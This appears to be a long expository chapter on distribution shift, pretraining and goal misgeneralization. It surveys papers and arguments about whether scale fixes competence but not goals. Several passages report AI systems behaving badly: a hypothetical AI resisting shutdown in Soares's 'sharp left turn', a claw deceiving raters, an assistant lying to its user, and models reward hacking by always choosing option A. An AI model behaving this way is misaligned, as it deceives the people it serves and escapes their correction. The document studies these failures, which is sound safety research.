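A shift is in-support if the training distribution could reasonably have produced every input the model later receives, so that only the frequencies change. If 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a model will probably rely partly on the setting to tell them apart, and its accuracy will fall if most test cats are outdoors, even though the training set contained some outdoor cats. A shift is out-of-support if it brings inputs the training distribution could not reasonably have produced, such as night-time photographs for a model trained only on daytime ones.

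The model makes errors on outdoor cats because it learned something misleading from its training data. It learned nothing about darkness from the daytime photographs, so what it learned in pretraining can still help.

### What the initial weights can change

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first worked this out for a very simple model. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and predicts the label y = 1 if the score is positive and y = −1 if it is negative. Training starts from some initial weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss

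L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

where the sum runs over the training examples. Pretraining enters only through the initial weights.

The theorem needs two conditions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than the whole input space, which means that some kind of variation never occurs in training. The loss must also have a minimum. Theorem 4.1 states that, with a suitable step size, gradient descent then arrives at

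ŵ = w* + proj(w_init)

Here w* lies in W and depends only on the training data, and proj(w_init) is the part of the initial weights orthogonal to W, and therefore to every training input.

The proof uses the fact that an example with input x can move the weights only along x. Training therefore never changes the component of the weights orthogonal to all the inputs. Within W, the span of the inputs, the loss is convex and has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point.

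For a new input inside W, the orthogonal part adds nothing to the score, so a pretrained model and a randomly initialised one give the same answer. For an input outside W, it does affect the score, so pretraining can help or do harm. W is wider than the set of inputs that training could have produced, so an out-of-support input can still lie inside W. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the theorem for intuition, which they test on real networks.

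### Tests on altered photographs

They made four altered versions of ImageNet.

| Shift | Training pictures | Test pictures | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a colour tint specific to their category, half a random tint | all have a random tint | in-support |
| Label shift | 500 categories are rare and 500 common | the rare and common categories swap | in-support |
| Unseen tint | no tint | random tint | out-of-support |
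| Flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support |

After fine-tuning on the training pictures, CLIP and a second pretrained network, AugReg, had substantial effective robustness on the unseen tint and the flip compared with a similar network trained from scratch. They had almost none on the spurious tint and the label shift.

There were two exceptions. Pretraining helped somewhat when 90% of the training pictures had a category-specific tint, and earlier work found that pretrained language models cope better with some spurious correlations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted pictures were so rare in the first case that the shift was close to out-of-support, and that pretrained networks learned more from the few there were. They explain the language-model finding in the same way. This is plausible, but it makes the rule harder to refute, because any in-support shift on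 which pretraining helps could be called nearly out-of-support.

The other exception was very light fine-tuning. CLIP kept much of its robustness, even to the spurious tint, if it started as a working zero-shot classifier and training changed it only a little. But it was generally less accurate on both ordinary and shifted pictures, so a developer would have little reason to fine-tune so lightly.

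Natural shifts are harder to classify as in-support or out-of-support, since a set of sketches may include a few that look almost like photographs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a network to tell ImageNet pictures from shifted ones and used it to estimate how likely each shifted picture was under each distribution. They counted a picture as out-of-support if it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet as under the shifted distribution. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped much more with the out-of-support pictures, even after adjusting for difficulty. The comparison is lopsided, though, because only 162 of the 50,889 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 renditions counted as in-support.

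ImageNet-V2 fits the rule less well. The method put 8,080 of its 10,000 pictures in the out-of-support group, yet pretraining added very little effective robustness on either group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that these pictures look much like ImageNet's own and may just be harder, in which case extrapolation was not the main problem. The rule therefore identifies shifts where pretraining can help, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. The 1.8-point ceiling applies only to fine-tuned models, since zero-shot CLIP was well above the trend on the same test.

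### Later and conflicting evidence

Pretraining can also make extrapolation worse. In an experiment that Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite, a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a category in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 hardly reacted to them. *LEVI* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that if the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data contain different spurious features, the fine-tuned model can end up with both, and may generalise worse than either the original model or one trained from scratch.

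A result in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) counts against a strict reading of the rule. In the training photographs, 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. A network without pretraining relied more on colour, while the same kind of network pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the true difference between the animals. The training set contained some light cats and dark dogs, so the shift was in-support. However, ImageNet includes dogs and cats, and a 95% bias is stronger than the 90% tint at which Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw pretraining begin to help.

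Recent language models still pick up spurious features from fine-tuning data, despite their broad pretraining. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on four classification tasks. They split the resulting change in the weights into components ordered by size and removed the smallest. In identifying toxic comments, this reduced the gap caused by the spurious feature by a factor of up to five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Sun and Troitskii call their evidence preliminary. An earlier survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), noted conflicting findings about whether the robustness gained in pretraining lasts through fine-tuning.

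### Repairing the data

If biased fine-tuning data cause a failure, better data should fix it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by training models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In CelebA, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender as a clue and will then tend to fail on blond men. CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch.

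They then built a set of just 64 pictures. Half were photographs of women from CelebA, and the other half were copies in which an image editor had changed blond hair to brown or black, or dark hair to blond. Apart from hair color, the two classes therefore had the same mix of ages, hairstyles and all other traits. CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 pictures was accurate and considerably more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on the whole of CelebA. A network trained from scratch on the same kind of data also became more robust, but needed many more examples to reach a similar accuracy.

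The small set contained no men, so a model had to extrapolate to them, and the pretrained network did this better. The edited pictures led the model to use hair colour, and pretraining helped it apply that feature to men.

### Retraining only the last layer

An even smaller intervention can work. In a typical image classifier, the earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer weights those features to choose a label. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a method called deep feature reweighting, which keeps the earlier layers of a trained network and replaces the last one with a new layer trained on a small set of examples in which the spurious correlation does not hold.

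One of their tests was Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds in training are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background the model handles worst. A new last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, and on recognizing blond hair in CelebA from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both, since the background and the person's gender had been useful clues for most pictures.

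The method works because the network has usually learned the intended feature as well as the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%. The network could tell the birds apart but gave too much weight to the background. By Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning test, it was capable of the intended task but was doing a different one. The same may be true of the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves.

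The Waterbirds network had ImageNet pretraining, which may have supplied its knowledge of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture below. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the digit and got every image wrong in at least one of the groups where the halves disagreed. A new last layer could still identify the lower picture if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck. A network may therefore never properly learn the intended feature if a much simpler spurious one predicts the label perfectly.

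Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found another limit of last-layer retraining using photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the features that the retrained layer kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and a new last layer cannot separate two signals that the earlier layers have combined.

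Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested pretraining and last-layer retraining, separately and together, on satellite images. The test images came from later years than the training images, and some regions were rare in the training data. Each method helped, the combination helped most, and the two methods mostly corrected errors on different images. This is good evidence that they address separate problems. On artificially altered images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared pretraining with training on randomly tinted images, and those two methods corrected more of the same errors.

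### A coin and a wall

Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply their theorem to classifiers, not to goals. A made-up, much simplified version of *CoinRun* illustrates how it might apply to goals too. A program has to move left or right. It receives two numbers, one for the coin's side and one for the end wall's side, with 1 for right and −1 for left. The designers want it to go to the coin.

In training, the coin and the wall are always on the same side, so every input is (a, a), where a is 1 or −1. The label gives the direction to move and is correct 88% of the time. Some labels must be wrong because, if all of them were correct, larger weights would always reduce the loss and it would have no minimum.

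On these inputs the score is a(w₁ + w₂), so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. It is lowest when the program assigns a probability of 0.88 to the correct side:

1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁ + w₂))) = 0.88, which gives w₁ + w₂ ≈ 2

The training inputs lie on the line through (1, 1), so the part that the data fix is w* = (1, 1).

Now suppose pretraining gives the program initial weights (1, 0), so it responds only to the coin. These weights are the sum of (0.5, 0.5), which lies along the training inputs, and (0.5, −0.5), which is orthogonal to them. Training replaces the first part with (1, 1) and leaves the second unchanged, so the program ends with weights (1.5, 0.5). If the coin is on the left and the wall on the right, the program's score is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, and it goes left to the coin. With initial weights (0, 1), it would end with (0.5, 1.5) and go right to the wall, even though it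 would behave the same way on every training input.

The result changes if the coin and the wall are sometimes on opposite sides in training. The inputs then span both dimensions, so no direction is orthogonal to all of them, and the data determine both weights.

| Training data | Initial weights | Final weights | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin and wall always together | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | the coin |
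| coin and wall always together | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | the wall |
| sometimes apart, labels follow the coin | any | (2, 0) | the coin |
| sometimes apart, labels follow the wall | any | (0, 2) | the wall |

The last two rows assume that the labels follow the coin or the wall 88% of the time.

### How far a linear model can be trusted

The theorem describes the weights at the end of training, which real training may not reach. If the coin and the wall are apart in only 2% of the examples, the difference between the two weights changes 49 times more slowly than their sum would at the same distance from its final value. If training stops early, a program could therefore keep much of its initial preference, as CLIP did after light fine-tuning.

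The program also perceives the coin and the wall perfectly, so even rare exceptions settle its weights in the end. Real inputs vary more. Lim and colleagues analysed linear networks trained to minimise squared error on groups of examples scattered around a centre. If the centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the trained network gives the direction of a group's centre a weight of size

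π / (σ² + π)

where π is the group's share of the data and σ² is the average variance within groups. Suppose that dark cats make up 47.5% of the pictures and light cats 2.5%. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are about 0.49 and 0.05. With a variance of 0.001, they are about 1.00 and 0.96. When the examples are scattered, the data can thus fix the weights in favour of the common pattern even though exceptions exist.

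A deep network differs more fundamentally from the program because it learns its features during training, its loss has many low points, and fine-tuning can alter the features that pretraining supplied. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour also affects which inputs it receives. The theorem doesn't cover such systems, so experiments are needed to find out whether the initial weights determine whatever the data leave undetermined.

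Some evidence from language models supports this. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned models on tasks that two rules solved equally well, one based on grammar and the other on a surface feature, such as whether a particular word occurred, and then tested which rule each model had adopted. Models could represent both kinds of feature after relatively little pretraining, but began to favour grammar only after more than a billion words, and further pretraining strengthened the preference. Adding enough examples that separated the two rules generally made a model favour grammar, which is consistent with the third row of the table.

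Those models are old and small, but *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports a related pattern in 11 language models. It tested whether models could extend newly taught relations between subjects and answers to other subjects. They did this better when a linear probe could already read the answers to the underlying relation from the pretrained model. The fine-tuned models' wrong answers also tended to match the probe's. Pretraining had influenced how the models generalized beyond the fine-tuning data, including their mistakes.

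### Goals left open and goals wrongly rewarded

Goal failures can come from out-of-support shifts, and capability failures may come from in-support ones, so we can't assume that pretraining repairs only capability failures. In *CoinRun*, training could not have produced the displaced coin, so the shift is out-of-support, yet the agents kept their skill and missed the goal. A satellite classifier can do badly on a region that was rare in its training data. That shift is in-support, but the failure may be one of capability.

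Whether pretraining can help a model learn the intended goal depends on whether training left the goal open or rewarded the wrong one. If the intended goal and a proxy always coincide in training, the data fit both, and pretraining may determine which one the model learns. That could be the proxy, as it would be for the program that started out attending to walls. Whether pretraining on human writing favours the goals people intend is a separate question. If the goal and the proxy instead differ in training and the reward follows the proxy, the model learns the proxy from the data, and better initial weights should make little difference by the end of training.

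Whether different pretraining could have prevented InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If its training included hardly any harmful questions, that training didn't settle whether the model should be informative or harmless, and a model with different pretraining might have refused. If raters saw such questions and preferred the informative answer, a better pretrained model would probably have learned to give the same advice. The developers would then have had to change the ratings, much as Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to change the photographs.

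## The argument that scale fixes competence but not goals

A larger InstructGPT might have given the same advice on shoplifting with fewer mistakes. More generally, some safety researchers expect that as models grow, they will stop failing through lack of skill but will continue to pursue unintended goals. The argument has four premises.

1. Scale, meaning larger models and more training data, makes systems more competent in new situations.
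2. Many different goals fit the same behaviour in training.
3. A system that acts in the world runs into evidence that its beliefs and plans are mistaken, but not into evidence that its goals are.
4. Scale adds nothing that would select the intended goal from the goals that fit.

The conclusion is that goal failures will persist as systems grow, and will do more harm because the systems will be better at achieving the wrong goals.

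The premises imply only that scale is no reason to expect goals to improve, not that any particular system will have the wrong goal. A training method that happens to produce the intended goal in a small model may also do so in a large one.

### From a comment to a theory

The commenter on Mikulik's note who made this prediction gave no argument for it. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supplied one in 2022. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version. When a system has a wrong belief, Yudkowsky wrote, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training then corrects the belief. Training does not similarly correct a goal that gives good results in training but bad ones elsewhere.

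Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), describes general competence as an attractor. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so systems with different training histories end up with similar skills. Those skills can serve many different goals, and Soares sees no similar force that would pull a system towards the goal its developers prefer.

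Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes able to master subjects far from its training. Soares predicts that whatever taught it to think accurately will still work, but that it will begin to resist being shut down, because survival is useful for almost any goal. He calls this change a "sharp left turn".

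Soares goes beyond the four premises by predicting that competence will leap and that the leap will destroy existing good behaviour. Someone who thinks AI will improve gradually can reject both predictions and still accept the premises.

### A better world model with a biased reward model

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains how greater competence could make a goal failure worse. It considers an agent with two learned components. A transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. A reward model, p(r_t | s_t), predicts the reward for a state. PlaNet, an agent of this kind, generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward and refines its plan accordingly.

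If engineers improve the transition model, the agent predicts the results of its actions better and should have fewer capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could increase goal misgeneralization, since the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

Suppose the desk-clearing robot plans like this, and its reward model gives a point for every empty desk. In the new building, 10 desks hold rubbish and 10 hold contracts. The owners gain 1 when the robot clears a desk of rubbish and lose 5 when it clears a desk of contracts. If each attempt to clear a desk succeeds with probability p, the robot's expected value to its owners is p(10 − 50) = −40p. A robot with the correct reward model would leave the contracts alone and have an expected value of 10p.

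| Chance of clearing a desk | Robot that values every empty desk | Robot that values removing rubbish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −12 | 3 |
| 0.95 | −38 | 9.5 |

A biased goal doesn't always have this effect. If only one of the 20 desks held a contract, the first robot would be worth p(19 − 5) = 14p, and its owners would benefit from a more skilful version despite its wrong goal. Extra competence makes things worse only where pursuing the proxy does more harm than good. The old building had no contracts on its desks, so training could not have shown which kind of building would come next.

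Most language models have no separate reward model to inspect. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much a single network plans towards goals it represents internally. The example therefore shows that competence can make a wrong goal more harmful, but not that today's models have such goals.

### A bad habit with logarithms

The fullest recent version of the argument is *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (August 2026), by Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the internals of neural networks. It grew out of his reply to a post that complained that many alignment proposals rely on "magic" generalization to unfamiliar situations.

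Bushnaq first argues that training can produce general skill even when its designers make mistakes. If they mean to train a model on weather records but accidentally use the Spanish Wikipedia, it will be worse at reciting the weather than they hoped, but it will still have learned something. Even a model that cheats on a difficult test has to be clever to do it. Training for values does not tolerate mistakes in this way. If raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, the model learns to be agreeable. A model with human-like empathy might also question whether solving ten million calculus problems was the best use of its time, and would then score worse than one without such concerns.

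This part of the argument is only partly about distribution shift. Bushnaq acknowledges that the trainers in these examples select the wrong thing even on the training distribution, so the feedback is at fault. His other point applies even when the feedback is correct, because it concerns what happens to small errors after training.

Suppose that the answers to logarithm problems in a model's training data nearly always began with the digit 2. The model learned to calculate logarithms but also picked up the habit of putting a 2 first. The base-10 logarithm of 50 is about 1.699, and the model answers 2.699. Since 10 to the power of 2.699 is about 500, a calculation that uses this answer can be wrong by a factor of ten. If the model is writing a program to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the program will work badly. A capable model will look for the fault, trace it to the logarithm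 and resist the habit when it tries again, without needing anyone to give it the right answer.

Suppose trainers try to reward niceness but accidentally reward flattery too, and the model comes to value both doing things that seem nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. Bushnaq thinks that if the model noticed the second desire, it would not try to remove it by default. The model can judge its desires only by its other desires, and these might lead it to give up niceness instead, or to combine the two into something new. The bridge program would work equally well in each case.

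But a model might want to have the values its trainers intended. It would then have a reason to correct its other goals, just as wanting a program to work gives it a reason to correct its logarithms. Bushnaq replies that the trainers would first have to instil that desire, and cleanly enough for it to dominate. This is fair, but the trainers would then need to get only one desire right, and the model could help them repair the others.

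### What corrects a belief, and what might correct a goal

The logarithm example favours the argument because the mistake soon causes visible trouble. Chess programs and software that checks formal proofs also provide immediate, reliable feedback. Byrnes points out that nothing similar exists for moral philosophy, macroeconomics or running a business. People still make progress in these fields because they can tell, imperfectly, whether ideas fit together. A model without that ability could keep a mistaken belief about economics for as long as a mistaken goal.

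A correction also has to last. A person who discovers a bad habit can still remember it a year later. Byrnes wrote that the publicly available models of the time could build on their corrections only within a context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Unless developers retrained the model, its habit with logarithms would return in the next conversation. A model that notices the mistake every time can still finish the bridge program, though, so this is less of a problem than it sounds.

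A more direct objection is that developers correct goals too. Ramana Kumar's *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022) collects arguments on both sides. One argument against the asymmetry is that data about human preferences affects a model through its loss, just as data about the world does. If a model flatters people, its developers can collect examples, penalise them and train it again. The usual answer is that this training rewards high ratings rather than what people want, so a model can also improve its score by deceiving the raters. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that people trained with feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked to the raters like grasping.

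A mistaken belief about the ball would have shown up when the claw closed on empty air, however it looked on camera. But people did discover the trick with the claw and could then have changed the camera angle, so goals can be corrected too. This depends on people continuing to check and on the system not getting too good at misleading them, whereas a system that fails at its own aims may detect the failure without help. The difference is largest for a system that works alone for long periods and smallest for one that people check at every step.

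### Reward as an influence on learning

Pessimists often add that every reward people can write down has flaws, and that a sufficiently capable system will exploit them. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objects that this confuses a training signal with a goal. Reward changes the network during training, but the finished system need not have reward as its goal, or even have a concept of it.

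In Turner's example, developers penalise a model whenever they catch it lying. If the model were trying to maximise reward, it would learn to lie when nobody could tell. But perhaps it lied only because it had learned in pretraining that a person would lie in that situation. The penalty weakens whatever produced the lie, and what replaces it could be real honesty, even though the developers missed many of the lies. Byrnes makes a similar point about people, noting that he doesn't want to take cocaine even though it would act strongly on his brain's reward system.

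The *CoinRun* agent supports Turner, since it ran straight past the only source of reward in the game, but it is not a comforting example. If a trained system doesn't simply adopt its reward as its goal, it can learn a good goal from a flawed reward or a bad goal from a faultless one. Turner allows that the model in his story might learn something quite alien instead of honesty. His objection therefore defeats one particular reason for expecting bad goals, but it doesn't affect the four premises, because none of them assumes that a system's goal is reward.

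### Evolution as a precedent

Both Soares and Bushnaq use human history as evidence. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, and it produced brains that can land people on the Moon but do not value having as many descendants as possible. People invented contraception, and most would object to losing their enjoyment of food even if they could calculate its reproductive benefits instead.

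Bushnaq adds a comparison with skills. A rush of adrenaline helped people who met a tiger but hinders a pupil in a maths test. The pupil knows this and tries to stay calm, because she wants to pass. People who use contraception also know that sex no longer serves the function it evolved for, but they feel no need to correct that.

Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. In Byrnes's summary, Pope attributes the human leap in capabilities to culture, because people pass on ideas far more efficiently than other animals do. Pope thinks language models are unlikely to make a similar leap because they already learn from what people have passed on. Byrnes replies that human progress also depends on discarding bad ideas and building on good ones. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more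 mathematics, without any new data. He expects AI systems to become able to do this in any subject.

This dispute is about how suddenly competence will grow, which matters to Soares's prediction but not to the four premises. Pope also objects, and Byrnes agrees, that evolution is too unlike AI training to tell us much about it. This objection does bear on the premises. In the comparison Byrnes prefers, the genome corresponds to the code that sets up a learning system, and training corresponds to what happens to a brain during one person's life. The brain learns from pain, hunger and sweet tastes, but it is never rewarded for the person's number of descendants. People who are indifferent to that number are therefore unlike a model that developers reward directly for the intended behaviour.

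Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who wants people to spread their genes. She gives them drives such as a taste for sugar, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, sees that they do well and leaves. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and contraceptives. People still have the same drives, but they have created options she never considered. The tree-chopping agent also caused a distribution shift when it cleared its own forest, but people keep causing new ones.

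People disagree about how badly Ev failed. Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace for the view that she did quite well, since people are not extinct and most still want children. She also didn't try to supervise people after she left, whereas AI developers can supervise their systems. Even allowing for these points, the precedent is a single case that differs from machine learning in almost every way. *CoinRun* is better evidence that skills can carry over when a goal doesn't, because its agents received a reward for the intended behaviour and researchers could repeat the experiment.

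### Knowing the intended goal and pursuing it

Beren Millidge argued the opposite in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). People usually find it easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Byrnes writes that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one. If developers can give an AI preferences of this kind, those preferences will cover actions that neither people nor the AI can yet perform.

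Several observations fit Millidge's view. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they know how to get it. Developers often build a reward model by adding a small component to a large language model, which suggests that the language model already has most of what is needed to judge an answer. Human writing is full of opinions about what is good and bad, so a model trained to predict it has to learn a lot about human values. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his job in AI safety because he expects current methods to be enough, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that pretrained models understand human values "fairly innately now".

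This is a good answer to the fear that an AI won't understand what people want, but the argument about scale concerns whether the AI will pursue it. Shah and colleagues' restaurant-booking assistant knew what Alice wanted and lied to her anyway. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires a system to be capable of the intended task, so better knowledge of human values can turn a capability failure into a goal failure without improving the system's behavior.

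Soares wrote in 2022 that language models' good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way about alignment. He used an analogy with chimpanzees, which follow human cues more easily than squirrels do. He sees no reason to expect that chimpanzees would be more willing than squirrels to give up their hunger and eat only for the sake of their genes if both species were made intelligent enough to understand evolution.

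Still, developers can use a model's knowledge of human values in training. A reward model that understands human values can rate situations that no person has rated, and developers can train a second model on those ratings. Kumar's collection includes the related argument that alignment needs only a pointer to knowledge the model already has. For example, training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to summarise text cost thousands.

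A capable system will search for whatever the judge approves, including plans it approves by mistake. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is excellent, and that the judge approves all the excellent plans but also 1% of the others. The judge classifies 99% of plans correctly, but out of 100,000 it approves 100 excellent plans and 999 that are not. An agent that tries plans until the judge approves one will choose wrongly about ten times out of eleven.

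Millidge suggests that the judge can treat anything it is uncertain about as bad. If that reduces its false approvals to one in 10,000 but makes it reject half of the excellent plans, it approves 50 excellent plans and about 10 others, so the agent chooses wrongly one time in six. This helps a great deal, provided that the judge knows when it is uncertain. Millidge accepts that a policy optimised against a reward model without restraint might find the model's weak points. Ngo and colleagues report that language models have often done this, producing text that the reward model scored highly and people rated badly.

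### Whether scale is neutral between goals

After *CoinRun*, it is hard to deny that many goals fit the training data, but the number that fit doesn't determine which one a system will learn. Training also tends to favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, and Brown and Young's agents chose fairly consistently between objects that their training had never compared. If these tendencies favour the intended goal, it doesn't matter how many other goals fit the data.

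Bushnaq agrees that neural networks favour simple solutions, but argues that this helps with skills more than with values. A simple solution that predicts the training data well will contain a good description of the world, because the world is in a sense simple. The simplest solution that scores well on human feedback probably won't pursue what the raters had in mind, since doing so would sometimes lower its score. The argument works if the feedback contains systematic mistakes, but it has little bearing on cases like the coin and the wall, in which the intended goal and the proxy earn exactly the same reward.

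In such cases the initial weights can decide the outcome, and a large model starts fine-tuning with weights from pretraining. So the premise that scale does nothing to select the intended goal is too strong if "scale" includes more pretraining data. One counterexample is the small language models that began to favour grammar over surface features as their pretraining data grew.

A rule of grammar is not a goal, and nobody can assume that human writing favours good conduct as consistently as good grammar. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes the hope that it might, in which case training on a few good actions could generalise to others through the concept of goodness the model learned in pretraining. The premise is easier to defend in a weaker form: scale doesn't reliably select the intended goal, and it selects against it where the feedback rewards something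 else.

### How wrong a goal has to be

Even if large models have somewhat wrong goals, the results may not be disastrous. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, criticises the step from strange motives to catastrophe. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, for instance on pictures altered to fool them, but they may still be reliable enough for their purpose. Carlsmith suggests that today's AI systems may similarly behave well because of a complicated mix of alien drives, and that more powerful systems could behave as well or better for the same reason. They would only have to act safely on the inputs that matter.

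Whether a set of inputs stays manageable depends on the system. A classifier receives the pictures people give it, but an agent that invents new technology also creates new situations for itself, as people did after Ev left them. Byrnes therefore thinks much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much the AI will do alone. Optimists tend to picture people clarifying what they want whenever the AI opens up a new option, while pessimists picture an AI that goes through many such changes without asking.

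The people who make these predictions also disagree about how well aligned current models are. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most of them pretty well aligned but is still very worried about their successors. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives a less favourable account of how they behave. Soares's theory is hard to test on either view, because he expects the decisive failures only after a leap in competence. He concedes that this is inconvenient and that sceptics are likely to remain unconvinced until it is too late. The four premises are easier to test. If they are right, then as models become more capable, failures caused by lack of skill should decline much faster than failures in which a model could have done what people wanted but did something else.

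## How the goals of trained language models hold up in new situations

Researchers can test that prediction on language models by giving models of very different sizes the same training and then asking them about almost anything. When a trained model misbehaves in a new situation, there are three main explanations. A model with a wrong goal does the same wrong thing wherever it can. A model that has learned a context rule behaves well or badly depending on a cue in its input, such as the topic or the format. An inconsistent model gives a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next, with no cue to explain the difference. Most experiments measure only behaviour, so researchers can't always tell which explanation is correct.

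### When the right answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment similar to *CoinRun* using school mathematics. They turned word problems into questions with four options and used reinforcement learning to train ten models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The correct option was always A in one version of the training set, while its position varied in the other. Every reward was correct in both versions, but when the answer was always A, a model could earn full reward by choosing A every time, without solving any problems.

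The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, was right about 67% of the time after training on questions where the position of the correct answer varied. After training on questions where the correct answer was always A, it chose A 99% of the time and was right 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Although the models scored near chance, the reasoning they wrote out before choosing often reached the right number, which suggests that they often still had the skill. In one example, a model calculates that two juice boxes cost $11 and $9 and that the difference is $2, which is option D, but then answers A. A judge model found this kind of mismatch in 66% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 6% after training on varied positions. A stricter check, which compared the final number in the reasoning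 with the correct answer, found it in only 19%, so the true share is uncertain.

By Shah and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization, since the model could do the intended task and did a different one. The goal is very simple, however, because the model had only learned to choose option A. Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. An evaluator who tried only one order would have wrongly concluded that the model preferred violence, or that it avoided it.

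Another 200 training steps with varied option positions almost completely corrected Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose the violent career in 70% of samples when it was option A.

### Training that selects a context rule

A model may contain several complete ways of behaving, and further training may change only which one it uses. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They labelled easy science questions "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to respond as one of two characters. Alice answers questions with label A and refuses those with label B, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model responded as each character about half the time.

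They then used reinforcement learning only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to 0%, because the model now always answered as Alice.

A little mathematics shows why. Let π_i(y | x) be the probability that character i gives response y to prompt x. The model mixes the characters with weights w_i:

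π_w(y | x) = Σ w_i π_i(y | x), where w_i = exp(η_i) / Σ_j exp(η_j)

If character i earns an average reward r_i on the training questions, the mixture earns R = Σ w_i r_i. Training that climbs this reward changes each η_i at the rate

w_i (r_i − R)

Suppose Alice is right on 60% of the questions with label A, Bob always refuses them, and both have a weight of 0.5. The mixture then scores 0.3. Alice's η rises at a rate of 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. The formula has no term for questions with label B, so their loss does not slow the change.

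Barzdukas and colleagues prove that characters with less than the highest reward eventually disappear from such a mixture. If two characters share the highest reward, the one with more initial weight grows relative to the other. Pretraining could therefore determine the outcome between options that the reward does not distinguish, as the initial weights did in the simplified program with a coin and a wall.

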